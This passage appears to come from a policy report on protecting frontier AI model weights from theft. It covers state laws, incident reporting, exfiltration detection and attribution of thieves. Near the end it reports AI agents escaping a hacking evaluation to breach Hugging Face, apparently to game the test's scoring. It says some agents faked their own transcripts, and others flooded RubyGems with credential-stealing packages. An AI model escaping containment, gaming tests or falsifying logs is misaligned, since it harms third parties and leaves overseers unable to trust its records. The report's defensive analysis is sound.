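**The American states.** Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two state laws. All three define a large developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out for Illinois.

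None of these laws sets a level of security. The developer describes its own security measures and then has to follow them. A company that promises SL4 and falls slightly short can be fined, while one that promises only SL2 and delivers it has complied, so developers have an incentive to promise little. It is also unclear which weights count as "unreleased". The word could mean the weights of models not yet on sale, or any weights the developer has not published. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed defines "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased". On the narrower reading, the duty ends just when the developer copies the weights to the many machines that serve its customers.

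These state laws barely cover theft itself. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains that Illinois treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. California uses the same definition. A developer would not have to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service copied its model and ran it quietly.

Only Illinois requires an audit. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The senate's text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read the material on site and take no copies. This precaution is sensible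 because an auditor holding a full description of the defences would be an attractive target for thieves.

But the developer still picks the auditor, so Karnofsky's worry about lenient auditors applies. The developer may also redact parts of the audit report to protect its cybersecurity, even in the copy that officials see, and the pages on how it guards its weights have the strongest case for redaction. The audits start in 2028, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal that would deal with lenient auditing more directly by having the government license and oversee auditors.

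Employees are another check on developers, and sometimes a better one than auditors. An auditor who comes once a year may not find out that engineers keep weights on their laptops, which their colleagues would know. California and Illinois protect employees who report such practices, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that those in California can sue an employer that retaliates. DLA Piper finds no such protection in New York's law.

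The fines are small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in under half an hour. The state laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement than through fines. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts these laws and voluntary federal testing among the building blocks of a national system, which is plausible as long as someone adds a security standard.

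**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page commitment. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of these efforts. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. It mentions cybersecurity as something to monitor in the models and says they should not hack other people's systems, but none of the four commitments mentions protecting the weights.

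The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also names no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

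The electricity industry moved slowly from voluntary to enforceable rules. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, it adopted voluntary reliability measures, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the rules enforceable in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. If AI security takes the same course, its rules may not become enforceable until after a serious theft.

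The administration has also asked for early access to models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order signed in June seeks a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Officials can learn a good deal in that month about what a model does, but very little about who could steal it.

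### Fining the victim

The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to hide thefts. This matters more with AI developers than with hospitals, because retaliation against the thief depends on evidence that only the developer holds.

One reply is to penalise developers for neglect rather than for the theft itself. A developer would be fined for sharing passwords even if nobody stole the weights, but not for losing them to a foreign state despite having done everything it should. The difficulty is that after any theft, an investigator can find something the developer might have done better. An approved security plan helps because the regulator has agreed beforehand what is enough, though a regulator that approved a poor plan may be slow to admit it. SAFE-AI mostly follows this principle, but it should probably drop "compromised sensitive systems" from its examples of critical violations, because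 including it comes close to fining a developer for having been attacked.

The other reply is a safe harbour, which spares a developer some or all of the penalty if it reports a theft promptly. Some invented figures suggest how much this would achieve. Suppose a careless developer discovers a theft. If it reports the theft, it will be fined $10 million and lose $50 million in business once the news is out. If it keeps quiet, there is a one in five chance that the theft will come to light anyway, in which case it will lose the same $60 million and pay an extra penalty for concealment. That extra penalty would have to be $240 million for concealing the theft to cost as much, on average, as reporting it.

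With a safe harbour that waives the $10 million fine, the extra penalty still has to be $190 million. If the regulator instead charges the fine but keeps the report confidential, so that no customers leave, reporting costs the company $10 million and staying silent costs it an average of $12 million, even without an extra penalty. On these figures, confidentiality encourages reporting far more than waiving the fine does. This result depends on the lost business being much larger than the fine, which seems likely for a company that sells itself as trustworthy.

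Existing regimes differ on whether to make security incidents public. The health department publishes every breach that affects more than 500 people on a page known as the "wall of shame", which punishes organisations for being attacked and reporting it. The Illinois senate's text exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. SAFE-AI would publish yearly statistics without names, and name only developers that fail to comply, which is roughly right. With so few frontier developers, though, readers may guess which one a statistic refers to. Confidentiality also has a drawback for the public, because customers and other governments may have good reason to know that someone has stolen a dangerous model.

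A safe harbour should not let a reckless developer off entirely. A reasonable compromise would waive or reduce the fine if the developer reports promptly, still require it to fix the fault by a deadline, and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. The $1 million that Illinois can fine a developer for a first failure to report is far too small a penalty for concealment.

### Small firms, and firms that the rules miss

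Security rules tend to favour large companies. Many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that the Pentagon's rules are a barrier to defence work, because these businesses have no security team and must pay the costs of compliance every year. Small health-care providers had trouble with the risk assessments that HIPAA requires. Fewer competitors would be a loss in AI, where a handful of companies already dominate.

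The objection is weaker than it seems for frontier models, because anyone who can pay for 10²⁶ operations of training is hardly a small business. A company that can't protect such a model perhaps shouldn't train one. Most duties in the state laws also apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

SAFE-AI is less careful, because its low-risk tier has no lower limit, so even developers of small models have to register them and meet the fixed controls. If those controls correspond to SL3, a start-up training a modest model would need a programme against insider threats to protect a model that no intelligence service wants. Mitch and colleagues can hardly have intended this, and a regulator could avoid it by exempting small models or setting a much lower standard for them. For small firms that do handle dangerous models, government help with training and testing, like that which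 the Pentagon offers its contractors, would be better than an exemption.

Thresholds based on revenue or training also leave out companies that matter. A new laboratory with billions from investors but little income could train a model as dangerous as any other and still escape the Illinois audit. The Illinois senate's text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model or starts its training, so a company that only hosts another's weights has no duties of its own under that text. Fireworks AI is such a host, though it is not known to hold the weights of closed frontier models. A rule that applied to everyone who holds a copy of a model's weights would cover both cases.

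## Detecting and reporting a theft attempt

To steal weights over a network, an intruder has to get in, find the file, gather it somewhere and send it out, and each step can leave traces. A frontier model takes up a terabyte or more, which makes its theft easier to detect than the theft of something small, like a password.

### Traces of a theft in progress

A developer can log every request to read the weights and compare it with normal use. If an employee's account connects from a new country, or a program opens the weight file for the first time, someone should call the employee to check. Researchers travel, work at night and write new programs, so most of these alarms have innocent explanations, and the developer needs enough security staff to follow them up. Careful intruders also avoid monitored machines. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly review of break-ins published by the Google-owned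 security firm Mandiant, finds that espionage groups and insiders hide on devices at the edge of a network, which many companies do not monitor.

Insiders are harder to spot because they have permission to be there. The useful signs are changes in behaviour, such as an engineer reading far more data than the job requires or trying to get round the rule requiring a second person's approval. Thiergart and colleagues match monitoring to the job, from periodic checks for most staff to intensive monitoring of those closest to the weights. Co-workers may notice something before software detects it. The EU's Code of Practice therefore asks developers to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

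Intruders often copy a large file to a less guarded machine before sending it out, a step called staging. A terabyte takes up noticeable disk space, and reading it all puts an unusual load on the storage system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers look for weights stored in the wrong place and remove them. This search will mostly find copies that researchers forgot to delete, which are also worth removing because a thief could find them.

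The last chance to notice a theft attempt is when the data leaves. Staff can monitor how much goes out, when, and to whom. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that servers that answer users also block any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request. An intruder then has to keep making requests, from accounts whose owners the developer may have identified, instead of just telling the server to send out the weights.

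### Decoys and tamper-evident logs

A developer can detect theft attempts with a decoy, a file that looks like the weights of a valuable model but contains nothing useful. Alarms on the real weights produce many false positives because people have good reasons to open those files, but nobody has a good reason to open a decoy. An attempt to copy it is therefore much stronger evidence of theft than an odd log-in. A backup program or a curious employee may still trigger a false alarm, and an insider who knows which file is fake will avoid it, so the developer has to limit that knowledge to very few people.

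Investigators also need to trust the logs, which a skilled intruder will try to edit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so changing an old entry changes its code and every later one. The developer regularly sends the latest code to a separate machine. If an intruder edits an entry and recalculates all the codes, they still won't match the copy on that machine.

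This exposes later changes to the log, but it doesn't restore deleted entries or help if the entries were false from the start. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion faked their own transcripts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A developer should therefore record what an agent does from outside the agent's environment.

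### How long it takes to move a terabyte

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, or about 28 hours at ten megabytes per second. Neither speed would necessarily stand out in a large data centre. A connection of 100 gigabits per second, running at full speed, could copy the whole model in 80 seconds, before anyone had time to react.

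*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed far more than previously assumed, which leaves defenders less time to stop a theft. However, the experiments used models much smaller than frontier ones.

To estimate a thief's chances, Brown and colleagues assume that the defender is equally likely to notice the theft on each day it continues. If the daily chance is 5%, for example, the defender catches an 11.6-day transfer about 45% of the time but a 28-hour transfer only 6% of the time. The assumption understates the chance of catching fast thieves, because a faster transfer is also more conspicuous. But to catch the 28-hour transfer as often as the slow one, the defender would need a daily chance of about 40% instead of 5%.

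Limits on outgoing data work even without monitoring. The cap that Thiergart and colleagues put on data leaving the weight enclave is physical, so it should hold even if the other defences fail. At a limit of 32 kilobytes per second, a terabyte would take about a year to leave, and the model might well be out of date by then.

A public service can't operate under such a low limit. Suppose it has 100 million users and each receives ten pages of text a day, the average Brown and colleagues assume. It would send out roughly three terabytes a day, or three times the size of the model. The developer can still limit each machine separately. A machine that serves 10,000 of these users sends about 300 megabytes a day, so it would take nine years to send out a terabyte. An intruder would have to control many machines at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends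 limits on outgoing data and reports that Anthropic uses them. These limits will have to loosen as services send more images, speech and video.

An intruder might hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers. To detect this, a developer can rerun a sample of the requests and check whether the model would have given those answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a monitor for such attacks on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model and type of attack. The monitor caught every crude attempt, typically within the first 15 answers, and raised no false alarms on the test's normal traffic. A better-informed attacker could sometimes stay below the monitor's threshold, depending on the model and the system running it. States are the attackers most likely to be well informed, so limits on outgoing data are probably a more dependable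 defence against them.

### What counts as an attempt

A regime that punishes attempted theft has to say what an attempt is. An intruder can get as far as any of four stages:

- **Probing:** someone looks for weaknesses in the developer's systems, or sends its staff deceptive emails, but doesn't get in.
- **Intrusion without access to the weights:** someone gets into the developer's systems but doesn't reach the weights.
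- **Partial copying:** someone moves part of the weights out of their secure storage, but not enough for a usable model.
- **Completed copying:** someone has a usable copy outside the developer's control.

Strangers probe every large company's systems all the time, and some of them are well-meaning security researchers. If probing counted as an attempt, the regime would have to retaliate every day or, more likely, ignore its own rule, and thieves would learn that the threat was empty. If only completed copying counted, thieves could keep trying without risk, and the penalty would come too late to recover the model.

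Intrusion is the difficult stage to classify, because the intruder may have wanted something other than the weights. The people who broke into Fireworks AI, for instance, seem to have been after paid access to models. American criminal law has a similar difficulty with attempts, and many states ask whether the accused took a "substantial step" towards the crime, one that strongly confirms the intention to commit it. A comparable rule would count an intrusion as an attempt if the intruder did something that makes sense only for a weight thief, such as trying to copy a decoy. Partial copying should always count because it leaves little doubt about the thief's intention, even though the harm may be small if, as Brown and colleagues assume, part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

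An intruder may also open the weights without, as far as anyone can tell, copying them. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from their secure storage, so it seems to cover this case. That definition makes sense for a duty to report, because a false alarm does little harm. It suits retaliation less well, because punishing access alone as a completed theft would give an intruder who had already opened the file no reason not to copy it.

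A clear line shows thieves how far they can safely go. A state could break into a developer's network and wait there for a better model without touching the weights. Ordinary computer-crime law would still apply to that intrusion, so it could be punished.

### Which thefts developers have to report

The main reporting rules in Europe, California and New York treat the same theft very differently.

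| Rule | Must a developer report stolen weights if no further harm follows? | Deadline | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on its wording alone | Probably not | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Five days after becoming aware | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services |
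| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", which it defines as incidents that cause a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude a copied file. The European Commission's guidelines nonetheless count serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, as serious incidents. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

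The Code is more definite, requiring a developer that has signed it to report within five days even if it only suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood". The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also keep the documentation for at least five years, which helps if investigators need to connect an old break-in with a new one.

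California, like Illinois, requires a report of a weight theft only if someone dies or is injured, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that late amendments added this condition. The amended New York law has the same condition, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California and New York shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

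Requiring a report only if someone is hurt makes little sense for theft. A report would help most when the developer discovers the theft, but at that point there is no harm to report. If someone is hurt a year later, the developer may never learn that the stolen copy was involved.

Failed attempts are even less likely to reach a regulator. The Code defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Its reporting rules mention near misses only as data that may support a report on another incident, and the developer can leave that data out of the initial report. A foiled theft could still qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach, but this is unclear, and companies may read unclear duties narrowly. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion but not about an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages,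 with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Under these rules, the officials enforcing a regime that promises to retaliate against attempts would often not learn of them.

California may change its law, as Executive Order N-9-26 requires state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition of reportable incidents. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to report near misses and any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no one is harmed. The word "unreleased" should be removed because it could exclude models already on sale. The institute also proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which matters because a developer that doesn't look for intruders won't discover anything it has to report.

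### Passing the warning on

A report to a regulator is of little use unless it reaches people who can act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the federal government, and New York's office can choose to pass them to other government bodies. EU regulators can share some information with their American counterparts. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Californian office has no authority to share reports with other developers, even if the same intruder is using the same weakness against them. The reports it receives may also contain too little to help anyone, since they only have to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description.

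A developer that finds an intruder should call the government's cyber specialists at once and send the regulator a fuller account later. The UK government's *Incident reporting* factsheet describes a slower process, for operators of important services rather than AI developers, in which a company has 72 hours to tell its regulator, which then tells the national cyber agency. A thief copying a terabyte of weights at ten megabytes per second would finish almost two days before that deadline. A bill before Parliament would change these rules.

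In return, intelligence services can help developers by finding things they could not find themselves. They may see a foreign group preparing an operation, or discover a developer's files on a server overseas. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning to AI developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It concerns distillation, but it shows the kind of information agencies can pass on. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the warning signs, including accounts that run day and night without the breaks a person would take, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies also suggest switching suspects to a weaker model without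 telling them, which is similar to using a decoy.

The warning was public, so the people it describes could read it too. For a weight theft in progress, agencies would do better to alert the affected developers in confidence. Even then, they may hesitate, because a detailed alert can reveal how they learned of the theft. Mitch and colleagues include sharing intelligence and information in the package of voluntary cooperation they describe, and companies can also warn one another directly. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that leading Western developers pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation. It is much less certain that they would tell competitors about a theft of their own weights, since that would be more embarrassing.

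### Thefts that nobody records

Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may see no sign of a successful theft. The closest data come from ordinary computer intrusions. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from intrusion to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities. Endigest, an automated summary of Mandiant's report, gives an average of 122 days for these two groups. At a rate of one terabyte every 11.6 days, a thief could copy about ten terabytes in that time.

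These figures overstate how well defenders do, because they include only the intrusions that someone eventually found. Criminals who demand a ransom also lower the median by announcing themselves. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, another automated summary, reports that 34% of victims learned of the break-in from an outsider. Police or a bank can find stolen credit-card numbers when they turn up for sale, but outsiders are less likely to discover a stolen model, because a government can run it in private for years.

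Records of theft attempts therefore understate both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. For example, if developers notice half of all failed attempts but only one in ten successful thefts, a record of ten failures and one theft would correspond to 20 actual failures and ten actual thefts. The true success rate would be one third, compared with about 9% in the records.

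## Identifying the thief, and how sure one can be

Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an intrusion, and with what confidence. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three questions that people often confuse: which machines took part, which person was at the keyboard, and which party is ultimately responsible. A developer that discovers a terabyte of its weights has gone to a rented server abroad has identified one machine, whose owner may have had nothing to do with the theft. In the case that worries most writers on weight theft, the responsible party is a government that ordered it.

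Lin invents an attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco to show how much the answer can differ depending on whether an investigator is looking for the machine, the person or the government responsible. The traffic comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas, but George has taken it over from a computer in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang. Two weeks earlier, the head of the gang had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who mentioned having problems with something at the San Francisco site. An investigator could identify every machine, and George too, and still not know whether to blame Russia. Computer evidence can't settle whether a remark over dinner amounts to an order, which is a legal and political question.

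How much an investigator needs to know depends on the response. To cut off a transfer in progress, the developer only has to identify the machine. Police need to identify a person. A government that wants to retaliate against another government doesn't need the thief's name, but it has to know who the thief was working for.

### Tracing the machines

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each marked with its sender's address. Senders can forge this address, but according to Clark and Landau's *Untangling Attribution*, people overstate the problem, because replies to a forged address never reach the sender. Someone stealing weights also needs the data to arrive somewhere, so there is always a path to follow.

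Intruders usually reach their target through other people's computers, breaking into one machine, using it to reach a second, and so on. Investigators have to follow the chain backwards using each machine's records. Some of those machines will be in countries that don't cooperate, and Clark and Landau mention anecdotal evidence that attackers choose such countries on purpose. Internet providers may also delete the relevant logs after a short time. Some officials have proposed redesigning the internet so that every packet identifies a person, but this would not help much, because the packets would identify the owner of a compromised machine rather than the intruder.

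Intruders save effort by reusing servers and web addresses, which lets investigators connect a new theft with older ones. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, add that a rented server may lead to registration records and logs at the hosting company. The developer can also plant a decoy file, watch how an intruder behaves around it, and recognise the same habits on a later visit.

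### Finding the people

The intruder's software is one clue. Much of it is too common to identify anyone, but some is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important parts that few people could have obtained.

Working hours and language can also help identify hackers. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the group's machines were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The Careto malware came from computers with Spanish settings and contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan warn that both clues are easy to fake, though investigators still use them to check a theory they already have.

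An intruder's mistakes tend to be more convincing evidence. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration records to trace an intruder who called himself "cpyy" to a man's name, and then to an online photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which turned out to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan think such a link between a person and an organisation can greatly strengthen a case, because hackers don't wear uniforms that show whom they work for.

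When an insider steals model weights, the developer's logs may show whose badge and password were used to copy the file, and questioning the employee may confirm it. The developer still won't know whom the employee was working for, since a spy's handler will have taken care to leave nothing in the logs.

AI agents are likely to make several of these clues less useful. An agent can work at any hour, write in any language and produce new software for each attack, so investigators will find fewer human habits to compare. But an agent that runs on a commercial service leaves records of the account, payments and instructions with the company that provides the model. A thief can avoid this by running an openly available model on private machines.

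### Who gave the order

Traces on computers rarely show who ordered a theft. To find out, investigators need all-source intelligence, which combines computer evidence with intercepted messages, reports from spies, satellite pictures and knowledge of politics. In 1998, investigators discovered that someone had been taking files from the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, but only after going well beyond the computer evidence, even studying old aerial images of suspect buildings for signs of recently installed communications equipment.

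A single report from a spy in a minister's office might settle who stole the weights. So might surveillance software planted in the thief's network before the theft. According to press reports cited by Lin, the United States used something of this kind to attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. These methods favour large states, because a developer can examine its own servers as well as anyone but can't tap a foreign ministry.

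Without such a source, the case rests on inference. In 2013 Mandiant blamed a unit of the Chinese army for seven years of industrial espionage. The unit had a suitable mission, staff and location, and the stolen information related to industries that China considered strategic. Mandiant admitted that another explanation was possible: a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had done the spying from right outside the unit's gates. Hardly anyone would believe that, but the argument would be much weaker in a city with several plausible culprits.

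States can also act through non-state agents, which *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats as a serious obstacle to bringing the sponsoring state to justice. Lin reproduces a scale of state involvement, in which a government may forbid hacking but be unable to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or carry it out itself. A retaliation provision would have to specify which of these count. If only direct orders count, a government can praise patriotic hackers, take the weights they steal, and escape the penalty. If toleration is enough, the United States could also be liable for thefts by American criminals whom it failed to prosecute.

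Investigators can identify hackers, contrary to common belief. Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at it and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. Rid and Buchanan argue that an investigator needs to find only one of an intruder's mistakes. However, the public record probably makes the work look easier than it is. Rid and Buchanan concede that the most convincing published evidence came from operators who slipped up or overlooked the traces they were leaving. A state that plans to steal a frontier model would presumably use its more careful people.

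### Putting a number on it

Investigators can combine clues using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Suppose someone steals a developer's weights, and investigators start by giving country A a 60% probability of being the thief, country B 30%, and everyone else 10%. These probabilities, called priors, reflect who has the motive, skill and chips. The investigators then find a distinctive hacking tool that appears in 70% of A's operations and in 20% of those by B or anyone else.

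Multiplying each suspect's prior by the chance of finding the tool if that suspect did it gives 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for A, 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 for B, and 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 for the rest. These add up to 0.50, so the probability that A is guilty is 0.42 / 0.50, or 84%.

Now suppose B knows that everyone suspects A and imitates A, so that the tool appears in 60% of B's operations. B's figure rises to 0.18 and the total to 0.62, and the probability that A is guilty falls to 68%. The probability changed because the investigators learned something about B, even though the evidence on the developer's servers is the same.

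More clues of the same kind don't help much against an imitator. Suppose investigators also find that the intruders kept A's office hours, and that the percentages for this clue are the same as for the tool. If B doesn't imitate A, the two clues together raise the probability that A is guilty to about 95%. If B imitates both, the second clue raises it only from 68% to 72%. An intercepted message that appears to discuss the theft helps much more. If investigators would obtain such a message in 30% of A's operations, but would mistakenly think they had one in only 1% of other cases, it raises the probability from 68% to over 98%. A single good spy can therefore be more useful than many technical indicators, provided the spy isn't a double agent.

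The conclusion also depends on the priors. If the investigators had begun with B at 60% and A at 30%, the tool alone, without imitation, would have raised A only to 60%, rather than 84%. Rid and Buchanan worry about investigators who expect a certain culprit and interpret the evidence to fit. American officials who have spent years chasing Chinese hackers may be right to suspect China first, but that suspicion gives any other thief a good reason to imitate Chinese hackers.

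All these percentages are invented, and real investigators seldom know how often a rival uses a given tool. Rid and Buchanan are openly sceptical of formal models in this field because they can suggest more precision than anyone has. The calculation is still useful for checking whether someone has thought about imitation, and for seeing what a figure like 84% means. An avenger who acts on it will punish the wrong party about one time in six. (Uncertainty of this kind also weakens the threat itself, since thieves can hope that someone else will take the blame.)

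### Evidence from the stolen model

A thief who leaves no trace while stealing a model still has to use it, so investigators may be able to work from the model itself. They would use a provenance test, which checks whether one model was derived from the weights of another.

Such tests are possible because each model starts from its own random weights. Two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they learn from the same text, while a copy keeps much of the original's pattern after further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test measures how closely the parts of two models match, then repeatedly shuffles the internal units of one model and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the real order should match no better than the shuffled ones. Among the 210 possible pairs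 of 21 openly available models, the test correctly identified every related pair, and it still worked when one model had been through a lot of further training.

A thief can defeat this version of the test by rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A second test by the same researchers still works after such changes, and even after the thief retrains individual layers, but it lacks the first test's exact error rate. Both tests require the weights of both models, which makes them easy to run if the thief publishes the model but nearly impossible if a foreign laboratory only sells access to it.

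Investigators who can't inspect a suspect model's weights have to judge by its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares how often two models produce the same output with how often unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the test flagged really were derived from the one in question, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The largest model tested had four billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

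Those error rates make such a test look more reliable than it would be in a real search, where nearly all suspects are innocent. Imagine 100 suspect models, of which one is stolen, and a test that detects a stolen model 85% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it will wrongly flag about five models, so a flagged model has only about a 15% chance of being the stolen one. This type of test may also confuse theft with distillation, which produces similar answers. Comparing the weights is a better way to tell the two apart.

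Developers can prepare for a theft by hiding a mark in the weights. Brown and colleagues tested such a forensic watermark on one layer of a small model. They used an error-correcting code to encode a 128-bit message, enough to record when and where the copy was made, and spread it over randomly chosen weights as tiny changes. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens (words or word fragments), fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and the code corrected them to recover the whole message.

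This takes so few resources that a developer could mark the copy in each data centre differently and learn which one leaked. The watermark test gives less assurance that the mark would survive a determined thief. The same paper predicts that thieves will compress the weights heavily and then repair the model with more training. In one of its experiments, the repair took a billion tokens, some 800 times as many as in the watermark test. The paper reports no test of the mark under those conditions, and the researchers say they didn't deliberately try to remove it.

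A developer also has to convince other people that its watermark is genuine. Because it could falsely claim to have found one after a theft, it should deposit the key with someone trustworthy beforehand. Once it publishes the key, thieves know which weights to alter. Even a perfect match shows only that a laboratory has the model. The laboratory may have bought it from the thief, or received it from an intelligence service without asking where it came from.

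None of these methods works if the thief never exposes the model, as when an intelligence service uses it privately to find software flaws or analyse intercepted messages. Clark and Landau make the same distinction between criminals, who have to show themselves to use stolen identities, and states, which can use stolen military plans in secret. A thief can also use the stolen model privately to train a second one and release only that, in which case a test on the weights would not detect the theft. Provenance tests are therefore most useful against companies that want to sell what they stole, and least useful against the states that RAND's upper security levels are meant to stop.

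### Two recent attributions

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described a group that used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and stated with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

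Anthropic was in an unusual position to identify the attackers, because they had been giving instructions to its own model. But it published very little that others could check. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that its report lacked indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and file signatures that other defenders could use to recognise the same attackers. The report also said little about how Anthropic linked a set of accounts to a state. The company may have had good reason to withhold this, since explaining how it recognised the group would help the group hide. But it also benefits commercially from appearing vigilant and from having a model powerful enough for spies to want. An outsider can reasonably accept that the campaign took place and remain less sure who ordered it.

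When Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July 2026, it could not say whose agents had broken in. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and found that they had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. The evaluation group METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

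Lin's three questions have different answers here, in a way he did not foresee. Machines were involved, but nobody was at the keyboard and, as far as anyone has reported, nobody gave an order. OpenAI is responsible in the sense that it built and ran the agents, but not in the way a government is responsible for spies it sends. The case also shows a weakness in the Bayesian calculation. An investigator who gives a suspect a prior of zero can never find that suspect guilty, however strong the evidence, and few people in early July would have put a respected American laboratory's test agents on their list of suspects. Anyone who had retaliated against a likely foreign culprit between 16 and 20 July would have hit an innocent party.

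Finding the answer took only four days because the party responsible checked its own systems and admitted what it had done, which a hostile government will not do.

### The cost of showing the evidence

A government that names a thief wants others to believe it, but the best evidence is often the most harmful to reveal. If a spy overheard the order, publishing the conversation may get the spy killed. If a program planted in the thief's network recorded it, publishing the recording will lead the thief to find and remove the program, and the victim will lose its warning of the next theft.

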